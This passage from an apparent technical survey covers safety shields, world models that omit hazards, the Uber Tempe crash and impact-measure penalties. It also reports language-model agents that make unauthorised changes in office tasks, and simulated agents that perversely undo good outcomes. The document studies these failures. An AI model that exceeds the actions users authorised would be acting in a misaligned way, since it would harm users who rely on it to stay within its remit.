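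*Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield that becomes more cautious only after its predictions start to fail. A simulated robot trained to cross a frozen lake of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. For the first 350 episodes, each action moved the robot one square, and the ordinary shield kept it out of every hole. Then the ice became slippery, and each action moved the robot two squares. The shield still predicted one, so the robot fell into holes until the shield's model learned the new motion.

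Their remedy adds a margin around each hole, as wide as the gap between the robot's predicted and actual positions. Averaged over 50 trials, the rate of unsafe states fell from 0.0156% with the ordinary shield to 0.0018%. In 60% of trials the robot avoided the holes entirely. However, the wider margins blocked the path it had learned, so it took longer to find a new one. In two trials it never settled on a working path after the ice returned to normal. The margin is also added only after a first wrong prediction, and that first error could send a drone into a wall.

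### Learned models with no place for the danger

People chose the variables in all of these models, but a learned world model forms its own. It compresses images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent state, then learns how actions change those numbers. If the sensors don't reveal a quantity, the latent state may leave it out. Kim and colleagues tested how this affects safety, using a robot arm and two tasks based on cooking.

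In the wax task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax exceed 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on camera and infrared images together, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. Each model had a safety filter that estimates whether the planned action will lead to overheating and, if so, hands control to a fallback policy learned inside the world model. The planned action was always to leave the pan in place, so the arm could succeed only if the filter interrupted and the fallback policy lifted the pan.

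The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the camera-only filter failed to do so in 85% of them. The camera-only filter failed because its model never received the temperature as an input. Its definition of harm was not wrong, since the labels that marked overheating came from the infrared camera.

The camera-only filter intervened, usually earlier than it had to, but the fallback it switched to mostly left the pan on the hotplate. In one recording the researchers examined, the camera-only model predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating. A missing variable can therefore lead a filter to choose the wrong response as well as to misjudge when to intervene.

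In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle starts on a hot patch of ground, and its camera shows burn damage only after it leaves the patch. A safety policy trained with infrared learned to accelerate away before the vehicle overheated, but one trained with the camera alone learned to stop on the patch, where the vehicle overheated and the damage never came into view.

In the rice task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle over a plate and must not spill. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle, and the rest used a bottle of rice. One model had only the camera, and the other also had a touch sensor on the robot's finger. The researchers switched the filter off, ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded what each model predicted just before the rice came out. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that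 caused one, while the model with touch made that mistake once.

Kim and colleagues call the failure in the wax task an estimation gap, because the observations do not show whether the rule is being broken right now. They call the failure in the rice task a prediction gap. The camera shows spilled rice clearly but not whether the bottle is full, so the model detects a failure only once it has happened.

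#### Measuring the gaps

To find estimation gaps, the researchers measure how much an observation X says about the safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". The quantity is called mutual information:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I(Y; X) by H(Y) gives a score between 0, for an observation that provides no information about safety, and 1, for one that removes all the uncertainty.

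| Task | Camera | Added sensor alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax (added sensor: infrared) | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Rice (added sensor: touch) | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |

The wax camera would have looked much better if judged by accuracy. A simple classifier labelled 87.0% of cases correctly from camera images and 96.9% from infrared. But when most cases are safe, a classifier can score well by labelling nearly everything safe. The mutual-information scores are lower bounds that depend on the same simple classifier, so a low score may also mean that the classifier missed information that was there.

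The camera's 0.962 in the rice task shows that this test misses prediction gaps. The researchers look for these gaps by comparing each model's predictions 16 steps ahead with what happened. Overall, the two rice models predicted 98.2% and 98.5% of outcomes correctly. When they disagreed, the camera-only model was right 25% of the time and the model with touch 75%, a difference that an engineer looking only at the overall figures would have missed.

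Both tests need correct safety labels, and the comparisons need a second sensor. For the wax, somebody had to know that temperature mattered and have a camera that could measure it. The tests are therefore useful for checking whether a learned model has captured a known danger, but they are little help in discovering one that nobody has thought of.

#### What the remedies cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only camera images but had to reconstruct both those images and the matching infrared ones. This was meant to teach the model how heat behaves, so that it would no longer need the infrared camera after training. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The camera images contained no more information than before, and the mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. The filter took the right action but timed it less well, lifting the pan earlier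 than the infrared filter did and at less consistent temperatures.

For the rice, they left the models alone and lowered the predicted spill risk at which the filter steps in. They used the 50 recorded spills to choose thresholds that should let through about 12% of spilling actions. For the model with touch, the threshold was 0.24. For the camera-only model it had to be 0.02, because so many real spills had come with very low predictions. The researchers then ran 50 new trials with each type of bottle:

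| Model | Full bottle poured | Empty bottle poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters reached about the intended level of safety. But the camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, and it kept spills low by blocking nearly everything. The adjustment made the robot safer without giving it any information about what was in the bottle. The adjustment also relies on future pours resembling the 50 spills used to set the threshold.

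### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail how the car's software predicted her movements.

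The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's possible paths from its recent positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal. The software could predict that they would cross, but only from their measured movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

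The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The car's records show the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
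| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

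For the first 4.1 seconds after detection, none of the paths the software predicted for the woman crossed the car's. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then held back from braking for one second. Its designers had built in this delay because they worried about violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. By the end of the delay, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design ruled out hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

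This was an unmodelled cause because, although a collision was on the list of harms and the sensors had detected the pedestrian, the software had no goal of crossing mid-block to assign to anyone. The NTSB attributes the wrong prediction to this omission together with a classification error and the rule that discarded earlier positions. Adding the missing goal for pedestrians might not have saved her by itself, since the software never classified her as one. Keeping her earlier positions would probably have mattered more, because they showed something moving steadily towards the car's lane, regardless of how the software classified it.

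People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, but the model did not properly account for this, much like the windy days in the drone example. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included practice responding to them. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and managed it with extra layers of protection.

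Uber's main protection against such gaps was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

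A second automatic check might also have helped. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched that system off whenever the software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

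After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because several parts of the software had changed, it is unclear from the simulation which change was responsible. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters.

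## Effects the model leaves out

In Tempe, the car's software counted collisions as harms but predicted the wrong path for the woman crossing the road. A safety check can also miss a harm when its predictions are correct. Suppose a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and how each move changes these, but not the rug on the floor. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot follows that route and dirties the rug.

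Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, use this example to introduce negative side effects, which they define as undesired, unmodelled effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In an earlier survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues classify negative side effects by seven properties:

| Property | Range | Example |
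|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | At the critical end, a self-driving car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Paint covers a mark on a wall, but nothing restores a broken vase |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A box-pushing robot often soils rugs if rugs cover most of the floor |
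| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot sometimes slips, and one slip in five scratches the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot detects the scratch but has no information that it is unwanted |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | The rug is dirty, but the box arrives on time |

Side effects are harder to catch in testing when they don't interfere with the task. If a side effect stops the robot from delivering the box, testers will notice straight away, but a soiled rug doesn't change the delivery time. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. A log of the floor area covered would probably have looked normal.

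The survey gives three reasons why models leave out these effects: the effects are hard to foresee, machines end up in places unlike those used for testing, and people differ in what they mind. Because people differ, even a complete physical model of the room might not be enough to determine whether a dirty rug counts as harm.

### Why a shield allows the push

The robot's state is (x, y, b), where x and y give its position and b is 1 while it is pushing the box. The safety rule can forbid hitting a wall but not soiling the rug, because a robot pushing the box at (7, 4) is in state (7, 4, 1) whether the rug is clean or dirty. The shield therefore never blocks a push for soiling the rug.

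More accurate probabilities would not help, and neither would treating the environment as an opponent, as with the wind in the drone grid. The opponent could choose any values of x, y and b, but no combination of them represents a dirty rug.

An engineer could forbid pushing in the cells where the rug lies, but would have to think of the rug first. The rule would stop working if somebody moved the rug.

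### Learning a penalty from feedback

The 2022 paper offers two remedies. One is to learn from feedback which actions people object to. The robot's model of its task stays as it is, and the method adds a separate penalty for side effects:

1. The robot collects feedback on its actions, either from a person or by exploring.
2. A learning algorithm uses the feedback to predict a penalty for every action, including those that nobody has judged.
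3. The robot makes a new plan. Among the plans that do the task well enough, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted penalty.

"Well enough" depends on the slack, which is the largest loss on the main task that the user will accept. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the algorithm solves the task twice, once normally and once with every action that causes a side effect disabled, and takes the difference. Suppose the direct route crosses the rug and takes 20 moves, and the route around the rug takes 23. The smallest slack is then three moves. If the rug covers the whole floor, disabling those actions leaves no route, so the user has to decide how much extra time to allow.

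Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in simulated rooms of 15 by 15 cells, where pushing the box over one type of surface carried a penalty of 10 and over another a penalty of 5. In a second simulation, a car splashed water if it drove fast through puddles, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. They simulated several kinds of human feedback, and averaged the results over 100 trials:

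| Feedback | What the person does | Result when side effects were avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | States the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Large reduction with 500 queries |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | Less effective, because the robot does not learn about mild ones |
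| Corrections | Interrupts the robot and names a better action | Needed few samples |
| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task acceptably | Better than no feedback, but more demonstrations did not always help |

The kinds of feedback that needed the least data were also the hardest for people to give. Corrections required someone to watch the robot constantly, and few people could state an exact penalty for a random action. Robots could also learn by exploring in a simulator, but a designer had to specify the penalties there.

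In rooms where every route caused some damage, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval worked less well there because the robot received the same rejection for mild and severe damage and so could not choose the milder option. In rooms where damage was avoidable, they varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. More slack tended to reduce damage and barely changed the cost of the main task.

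The method puts the task first, so it suits only side effects that people can tolerate. A delivery company might reasonably accept a few splashed pavements for the sake of speed, but not a rider's broken neck. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead puts a limit on harm first, and the agent pursues its own objective within that limit. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that safety-critical side effects may need this order.

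#### What the robot must already represent

Learning from feedback also requires the robot's state to contain the features that determine the penalty. In the successful box experiments, the learning algorithm received the type of surface under the robot and whether the robot was pushing. When the researchers withheld the surface type, the algorithm received conflicting feedback, because pushing was acceptable on some surfaces but not others, and the robot became worse at avoiding side effects. The same happened to the car when they withheld information about puddles and pedestrians.

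In the earlier example, suppose each push over the rug carries a penalty of 10, so the direct route has a true penalty of 60 and the detour has none. If the learner gets feedback on the direct route but has no information about surfaces, its best estimate is the route's average of 3 per push. It then predicts a penalty of 60 for the direct route and 69 for the detour, which makes the robot prefer to cross the rug.

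Coordinates would help a little, because the robot could learn which cells to avoid in one room. But it could not apply the lesson to a rug in another room, or to the same rug after someone had moved it. The robot can learn from the feedback that something is wrong, but it needs a suitable variable to learn what it is.

### Changing the environment

The other remedy is to change the environment instead of the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) proposed this in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, partly because a robot may lack the features it would need to learn from feedback. They cite Amazon, which improved its warehouse robots' performance by covering skylights to reduce glare and by redirecting air conditioning units.

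In environment shaping, a "designer", usually the person using the robot, works from examples of the robot's planned routes:

1. The robot plans its task and shares some sample routes.
2. The designer estimates the damage those routes would cause. If it is tolerable, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the designer picks the change to the room with the highest value of (reduction in damage) − (cost of the change).
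4. The robot plans again in the changed room. If it can no longer do its task within the allowed slack, the designer undoes the change and tries another.

In the box experiment, the penalties were 5 for each push over the rug, 0.4 per unit of area for removing the rug, and 0.2 per unit of area for covering it with a protective sheet. For a 10-unit rug that the robot crosses in six pushes, the net benefit would be 30 − 2 = 28 for the sheet and 30 − 4 = 26 for removal, so the designer would choose the sheet.

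Another advantage of the sheet is that it cannot disrupt the robot's task. The robot's model contains neither rugs nor sheets. This omission caused the damage, but it also means that covering the rug cannot change the robot's plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this a policy-preserving modification.

The researchers gave the designer 24 possible changes and allowed no loss on the task. The designer needed at most five sample routes to choose a change that prevented the damage. Considering only three varied options worked about as well as considering all 24 and halved the number of changes the designer had to test. Learning from feedback failed in this experiment because the robot lacked the necessary features and avoiding the damage would have caused more task loss than was allowed.

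In a driving simulation, the designer could fill potholes or lower speed limits. The designer eliminated the side effects when given all the options and ten sample routes, but only reduced them when limited to four options.

Shaping still depends on somebody noticing the damage and having the authority to change the surroundings. In the box room, the same person is bothered by the dirt, owns the rug and uses the robot. In the paddock, the rider has no control over the drone's route, nor can the drone operator decide where people ride. The method also doesn't account for other machines or future tasks, so moving the rug out of one robot's way could put it in the way of another.

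### Penalising change without naming harms

Both remedies need somebody to identify the harm, even if only after it has happened. An impact measure is meant to avoid this by penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, whatever the change is. In the version by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent maximises

task reward − β · d(s; s′)

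where s is the state after the action, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference between them, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will not break a vase to save a few steps, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop changes it didn't cause. In a simulated restaurant, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. A "stepwise inaction" baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

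#### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure the difference between states by how many options the agent has lost. Let R(s; z) be how easily the agent can reach state z from state s, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain and immediate. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the states in the model:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state z. In one test, an agent could take a short route by pushing a box into a corner, where it would stay forever, or a slightly longer route that left the box movable. The short route puts more states out of reach, so the penalty led the agent to take the longer one.

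#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to pursue other goals instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and calculates

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent scales this penalty, multiplies it by a chosen weight λ, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

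The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers reason that a serious change, such as breaking a vase, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones people care about. The full method passed all five of their tests, while relative reachability with a different baseline passed three.

#### A billion coarse variables

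Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a much more powerful system in mind, one that might take over the world's resources to make paperclips. They propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a full set of values for these quantities, the penalty is

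R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

This is the largest difference that switching the system on makes to the probability of any set of values. The hope is that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of the quantities. Nobody has to measure the quantities, because the system estimates the probabilities itself.

### The penalty for a dirty rug

None of these measures needs a list of harms, so they might seem to avoid the problem of the safety model's boundary. The box room offers a simple test. Suppose that (x, y, b) has N possible values, that the robot can get from any of them to any other, and that it cannot clean a rug. Ignore travel time, so that R is 1 for every reachable state and 0 for the rest. The relative reachability penalty for pushing the box onto the clean rug is then:

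| Variables in the state | Reachable after doing nothing | Reachable after the push | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, b | N of N | N of N | 0 |
| x, y, b and whether the rug is clean | 2N of 2N | N of 2N | 0.5 |

With the extra variable, the push makes every clean-rug state, half of all states, permanently unreachable. Without it, every state stays reachable and the penalty is zero. If travel time counts, the push may get a small penalty for moving the robot, but the same push over bare floor gets the same penalty.

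AUP has the same limitation if its auxiliary goals are functions of (x, y, b). Every Qᵢ then has the same value whether the rug is clean or dirty, so adding more random goals would not penalize soiling it. Increasing λ would only make the robot less likely to move.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure would also give a penalty of about zero, since a dirty rug does not affect the air pressure in Dhaka. They want to stop a system from taking over the world and are content to ignore small accidents, so this is hardly a criticism. But the measure would also give a penalty of about zero for a fall in a paddock.

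*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) points out that calculating reachability or reversibility "presupposes a world model that already contains the relevant stakeholders, options, and consequences". The paper tests whether language models can write such world models from plain English descriptions. For nine simple games, 134 of 135 generated models passed a strict check that they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. The main error was adding things that did not belong. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a model's contents are right, even when the rules of the game are known.

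The 2022 box-and-rug paper provides similar evidence. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted relative reachability to use a learned model of side effects, and the method performed poorly no matter how much feedback they collected. With a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better, sometimes almost as well as an agent that knew every penalty in advance.

The early grid-world successes provide little evidence about effects that a model omits, because the vase, the sushi and the box were all in the state. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and most of the agents that Turner and colleagues compared in 2019 also planned with perfect models.

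### Could raw observations reveal unlisted effects?

The best reply is that an agent can use camera images instead of relying on variables chosen by an engineer. A camera records the rug even if the engineer didn't think to include it. If the auxiliary goals depend on the camera image, a stain could change the agent's ability to achieve them and so produce a penalty.

The strongest evidence for this comes from SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds in which patterns of cells grow, move and die according to simple rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced these worlds, states that impact measures needed further research before they could work in such large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, without telling the agent that the fragile green cells mattered.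 The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while recording what it observed. A neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
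| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These results support part of the reply. An agent can learn to leave something alone without anyone labelling it as valuable, and its performance on the task may drop only slightly or even improve. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve.

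But the green cells were in the agent's observations from the start. At every step it received a 25 by 25 grid of cells centred on its position. The experiment showed that the designer did not have to list the harms, but it did not test what happens when the agent cannot observe the thing it damages. The camera in the wax experiment could not measure temperature, so an auxiliary goal based on its images would have had the same difficulty.

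Compression can also lose information. A stain that covers 1% of an image might hardly affect a single number that summarises the whole image. The researchers suggest that one number may be too few to represent many different environments. Using more numbers did not solve the problem in their tests, because the resulting goals were harder to learn and side effects usually increased. Side effects also tended to increase as the agent trained in more varied worlds, which is discouraging for a robot that has to work in many homes.

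An agent must also learn how its actions affect the auxiliary goal, and it may do damage while learning. In SafeLife, this learning took about a million steps, before the penalty was applied. A household robot that learned this way might soil many rugs before the penalty took effect.

The horse in the paddock is a harder case than the rug. A drone with a downward-facing camera might record the horse bolting, but the rider's fall would not change where the drone could fly or what it could deliver. The fall would affect an auxiliary goal only if that goal's reward depended on the rider. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes a related criticism of AUP, that the futures it protects are the agent's own options.

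Later methods have changed what the penalty compares. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that estimates the value of its actions in imagined situations and penalises only losses relative to doing nothing, so it can still make improvements. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scoring functions, including smaller AI models, and adjust the penalty based on the harm observed so far. A scorer that had learned about rugs from photographs could flag a push that no engineer had thought about, but it would still need to receive an image of the rug and predict what the push would do to it.

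Outside a grid, doing nothing can be a poor baseline for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so it carries no penalty. A drone whose motors stopped in mid-air would be a similarly poor baseline.

### Side effects of software agents

Research on side effects increasingly focuses on language-model agents that use email, calendars and other software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 office tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, rather than the usual list of harms. Any unlisted change counts as a side effect, apart from routine bookkeeping. For example, if a user asks an agent to move a meeting, sending new invitations to outside partners may count as a violation.

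Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% did, and checking only whether the agent had finished the job would have missed them. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests where the agent should have asked first, such as a request to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails had that subject. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

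A list of permitted changes has an advantage over a list of harms because it can catch a change that nobody foresaw. But the benchmark counts only changes made through its own tools, and it does not count reading. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines tasks in which reading something can remove an option the agent needs, and the agent cannot restore that option during the task.

Training agents to avoid unnecessary actions has also proved difficult. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that adding examples of unwanted tool calls to the training data worked no better than training on good examples alone. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact a user meant when it was unclear.

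The same approach could give the box robot a rule that only the positions of the robot and the box may change. Dirtying the rug would break that rule, but a log of only those positions would show no violation.

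## Deciding what a safety model must contain

The box robot's model needed a variable for the rug, but not one for the colour of the walls. A model cannot include everything, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of states. Adding thirty would turn the 602 states of the water-tank game into about 646 billion. An engineer therefore needs a way to tell which variables a check can leave out.

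### When a variable can go

Split the state into x, the variables that will stay, and y, a variable that might go. Let Allow(x, y) be the set of actions that the check permits when its model includes y, and Allow′(x) the set it permits when its model does not. Then y is irrelevant to safety if

Allow(x, y) = Allow′(x) for every state (x, y) that can occur

and y is safety-relevant if the two sets differ in even one such state. A variable can change the predicted risk and still be irrelevant, as long as the risk stays on the same side of the limit.

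Take the weather in the drone grid, and suppose the operator knows each morning whether the day is windy. Two of the moves near the buildings have risks that depend on it:

| Move | Risk on a calm day | Risk on a windy day |
|---|---|---|
| East from 3A | 0.0475 | 0.1875 |
| North from 4A | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Whatever the weather, the shield blocks both moves if the limit is below 0.0475 and allows both if the limit is 0.25 or more. The weather changes a verdict only when the limit lies between these values, so an operator who sets the limit below 0.0475 can leave weather out of the model.

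The design of the shield matters too. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a rule allows some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. In the paper's example, chance sends the agent down one of two branches, each with a risky action available. An agent that would take the risk on only one branch stays within the limit of 0.5, but an agent that would take it on both is certain to end in a bad state. The shield has information only about the branch the agent is on, so it cannot distinguish the two agents.

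Designers must therefore choose which safe behaviour to give up, and their choice affects what the model needs. One shield proposed by Heck and colleagues adds up the risk already taken, so the agent's past moves become a safety-relevant variable.

The definition compares a smaller model with a larger one, and nothing in it shows that the larger one is complete.

### Tracing dependencies back from the rule

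Comparing the two sets of allowed actions directly would mean solving the large model first, which is the work the engineer hoped to avoid. Cone-of-influence reduction needs only a record of which variables depend on which. Biere, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Verifying Safety Properties of a PowerPC Microprocessor Using Symbolic Model Checking*, describe it as a well-known technique for checking circuits. It has three steps:

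1. List the variables that the safety rule mentions.
2. For each variable on the list, add every variable that its next value depends on.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing, then delete every variable that is not on it.

The deleted variables cannot affect whether the system obeys the rule. For a delivery drone that must not hit a building, the dependencies might look like this:

| Variable | Its next value depends on |
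|---|---|
| Drone's position | Position, thrust, wind |
| Thrust | Battery power |
| Battery power | Battery power, temperature |
| Alarm in the crowd below | Drone's position, thrust |

The rule mentions only the drone's position, since buildings don't move. Position depends on thrust and wind, thrust depends on battery power, and battery power depends on temperature. The trace therefore reaches temperature in three steps, even though temperature seems unrelated to hitting buildings. If the engineer had treated thrust as constant, the trace would have stopped before reaching temperature, and temperature would have been deleted. That deletion would have followed correctly from the table, but the table would have been wrong on a cold morning.

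The crowd is left off the list because the table shows the drone affecting the crowd but not the crowd affecting the drone, so tracing causes backwards never leads to the crowd. This omission is correct for a rule about collisions, and the crowd would be included only if someone wrote a rule that mentions it. The Canberra ravens, however, attacked the drones, so a table that recorded this would bring the birds into the model even under a rule that counted only collisions.

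#### How much the trace removes

Biere and colleagues tested one circuit with 265 one-bit memory cells, where two of the rules depended on 113 cells and a third on only 23. The model needed to check one rule can therefore be several times larger than the model needed to check another rule for the same machine. In the other four circuits, the rules depended on between about a fifth and almost three quarters of the cells.

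A limited lookahead shrinks the model further. If each dependency takes one step to act, temperature affects battery power in one step, thrust in two and position in three. A check on position that looks only two steps ahead can therefore ignore temperature. Biere and colleagues used this idea to shorten the logical formulas their software had to solve. Compared with ordinary cone-of-influence reduction, the average formula was 43% shorter at a lookahead of one step, but only 4% shorter at 20. A longer lookahead takes more computation, both because there are more steps to predict and because more variables can affect the result in that time.

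Tracing dependencies tends to keep too much in the model. *On-the-fly Cone-of-Influence Reduction for Model Checking Concurrent Software* (Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues) gives the example of a program that sets x to 1, then sets x to 2, then copies x into y. A simple dependency graph links y to the first instruction, even though the second overwrites its result. The paper's method checks again at each point in a run whether anything can still use a result. It eliminated about 20% of instructions on average, including some that matter at other points in the run. For a drone, the equivalent would be to drop the wind from the model after landing.

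An unnecessary dependency costs only computing time, whereas a missing one can delete a variable that matters.

Planners do similar pruning for a different purpose. *Task Scoping* (2020) presents an algorithm that deletes variables and actions that are provably irrelevant to a goal, and proves that this preserves the best plans. If the goal is to get a box across a room quickly, the rug is irrelevant and can be deleted. A safety check that used the planner's pruned model would also omit the rug.

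### Replacing the outside world with a prediction

A dependency trace can end up including nearly everything. For example, the wind depends on a weather system, and the path of another company's drone depends on that company's orders. Influence-based abstraction keeps the agent's immediate surroundings and replaces everything beyond them with a prediction of how it affects them. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) defines this abstraction for settings with several agents and shows that it also applies to one agent acting alone.

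The method has three ingredients. The local variables, x, must include everything that directly affects the agent's observations or rewards. The influence sources, u, are the outside variables that act on the local ones directly. The influence, I(u | D), is the probability of each value of u given D, the parts of the agent's local history that help to predict it. The local model then uses

P(x′ | x, D, a) = Σ P(x′ | x, u, a) · I(u | D)

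where a is the action, x′ is the next local state and the sum runs over the possible values of u.

*Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) illustrates this with a rover on another planet. A satellite may send the rover a route plan, which makes each step more likely to succeed. The satellite's decision to send one may depend on its own battery and on the needs of other rovers. The rover's local variables are its position and whether it has a plan, and the only influence source is the satellite's decision. To predict that decision as well as possible, the rover needs only the record of when plans were available.

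The drone can treat gusts in the same way. With the same mix of calm and windy days as before, the prediction depends on what has happened so far:

| The day's record | Chance that the next move brings a diversion |
|---|---|
| No moves yet | 0.090 |
| One undisturbed move | 0.083 |
| One diversion | 0.161 |

Flying east from 3A on the day's first move leads to a crash if that move is undisturbed and the next one is disturbed. The risk is 0.91 × 0.083, or about 0.0755, which matches the true average over calm and windy days. The local model gives the right answer without a weather variable because it keeps a record of the diversions.

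#### What the theorem preserves

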